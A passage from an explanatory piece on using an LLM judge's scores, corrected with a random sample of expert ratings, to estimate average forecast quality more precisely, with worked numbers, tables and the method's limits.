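estimate = experts' average on the sample − w × (judge's average on the sample − judge's average on all forecasts)

A weight of 1 gives the simple correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) shows how to choose the weight w from the data so that, with reasonably large samples, the result is essentially never worse than using the expert ratings alone. Statisticians have long used the same idea, called control variates.

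To find the best weight, suppose the judge has scored so many forecasts that its overall average is practically exact. Let σ_E and σ_J be the standard deviations of the experts' and the judge's scores. With n expert ratings, the variance of the estimate is

(σ_E² − 2w r σ_E σ_J + w² σ_J²) / n

This is smallest when w = rσ_E/σ_J. Substituting that value gives

(1 − r²) σ_E² / n

With expert ratings alone, the variance would be σ_E²/n. Using the judge's scores as well multiplies it by 1 − r², because those scores predict a share r² of the variation in the experts' scores and only the remaining variation adds sampling error.

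### What 200 expert ratings buy

Suppose a model has written 5,000 forecasts and experts rate a random 200 of them on a scale from 5 to 25. Their ratings average 15.3. The judge's scores average 18.6 on the same 200 forecasts and 18.2 on all 5,000. Both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 4 and correlate at 0.45, so the best weight is also about 0.45. By chance, the judge's average is 0.4 points higher on the sample than on all the forecasts, so the weighted correction lowers the experts' average by 0.45 × 0.4, to 15.1.

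| Method | Estimated expert average | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 18.2 | ±0.11 |
| Experts alone | 15.3 | ±0.55 |
| Simple correction (w = 1) | 14.9 | ±0.58 |
| Weighted correction (w = 0.45) | 15.1 | ±0.50 |

The judge alone gives by far the narrowest margin, but around a figure that is about three points too high. The weighted correction is about as precise as 250 expert ratings would be without the judge. The saving depends strongly on the correlation:

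| Correlation (r) | Variance multiplied by | Expert ratings needed to match 200 without the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.89 | 178 |
| 0.45 | 0.80 | 160 |
| 0.60 | 0.64 | 128 |
| 0.80 | 0.36 | 72 |

A correlation of 0.45 therefore saves about a fifth of the expert ratings, and 0.80 saves nearly two-thirds. Noise in the experts' ratings also limits the saving. In ACE, even a judge that matched the raters' shared view perfectly would correlate at only 0.57 with a single rater, so it would save only a third of the ratings. With a fixed budget, rating 200 forecasts once is also better than rating 100 twice, if the researchers assign raters to forecasts at random.

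Savings in practice have been modest. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) estimated how often people prefer one chatbot's answers to another's. Using GPT-4 as the judge reduced the number of human ratings needed by about 12%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. A smaller judge saved 8% on one dataset, and 25% after the researchers trained it on human verdicts about other chatbots. Training the judge to imitate people is useful here because the aim is to estimate what people would say. The savings predicted from the correlation closely matched the actual ones, so a small pilot can show whether the method is worthwhile.

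A stricter limit applies when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. For scores that are simply right or wrong, *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no unbiased correction can then cut the number of expert labels by more than half. Cutting it by half requires a correlation of about 0.71 between the judge's and experts' scores, so a judge with a correlation of 0.45 is well short of that limit anyway.

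### What the correction can't do

Correcting the judge's scores with expert ratings makes their average valid, but not the individual scores. It doesn't change the order of the forecasts, so the judge is no better at picking the best one.

The correction also has to be made separately for each model, because the judge may overrate some models more than others. Suppose expert ratings would average 4.2 out of 10 for one model and 4.0 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.85 across individual forecasts. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers need about 280 expert ratings per model without the judge, and about 230 with a judge whose scores correlate with the experts' at 0.45 on each model's forecasts. Saving about 50 ratings per model is worthwhile, but the remaining ratings still take a lot of expert time.

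The sample of forecasts that experts rate must also be random. If they rate only the forecasts they find interesting, the judge's error on those may differ from its error on the rest.

Finally, the method corrects the judge towards the experts' ratings, even where the experts are wrong. If experts overrate long rationales, the corrected average will have the same bias. For questions that have resolved, researchers could correct the judge towards accuracy by using outcomes instead of expert ratings. But if the judge's scores correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at 0.16, as the reasoning markers did in the later forecasting experiment, using the judge would reduce the number of outcomes needed by less than 3%. Questions that resolve early are also not a random sample of all questions.
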